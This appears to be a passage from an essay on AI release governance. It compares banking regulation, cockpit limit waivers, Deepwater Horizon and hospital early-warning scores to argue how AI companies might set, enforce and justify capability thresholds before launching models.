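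Banking shows why a company should consider when a trigger will fire, as well as how many dangerous cases it will catch. Operational limits, such as a halt after a break-in, fire late, while tests before release give an earlier but less certain warning. GAO's findings on bank regulators support using both and attaching mild consequences to the early signal, because regulators who merely had permission to act early often didn't.

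The cockpit findings suggest that staff should track how often leaders waive a limit and what happens afterwards. They should be careful about what they infer from a good outcome. If each launch above the limit carries a 10% chance of serious harm, a company has a 59% chance of making five such launches without any (0.9⁵). If that happens, the product team can cite five successes before the sixth launch, and an evaluator who invokes the limit could seem to have been wrong five times.

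A safety team could learn from Deepwater Horizon to write down, before a test, which results would count as a failure and who may accept an innocent explanation for a strange result. That person shouldn't be the one trying to finish the job. This would be useful even where nobody can justify a precise threshold, because the team would still have to agree on what such a result means with someone less eager to move on.

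The percentages don't carry over to AI. Crews land thousands of planes a day and wards take readings around the clock, whereas an AI company may release only a few major models a year. People who repeat a decision that often can become careless, while a chief executive facing a single launch may not. Bank regulators also have legal powers that an evaluator lacks, so their success in closing banks is weak evidence that she could stop her employer.

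AI limits also lack the track record that gives a nurse's score much of its authority. Researchers designed the original NEWS score to predict deaths within 24 hours, and hospitals have been able to check it against many patients. Nobody has tracked hundreds of models that got into thirteen practice networks to see how many went on to cause a disaster, so the head of evaluations can't defend the limit of ten with similar evidence.
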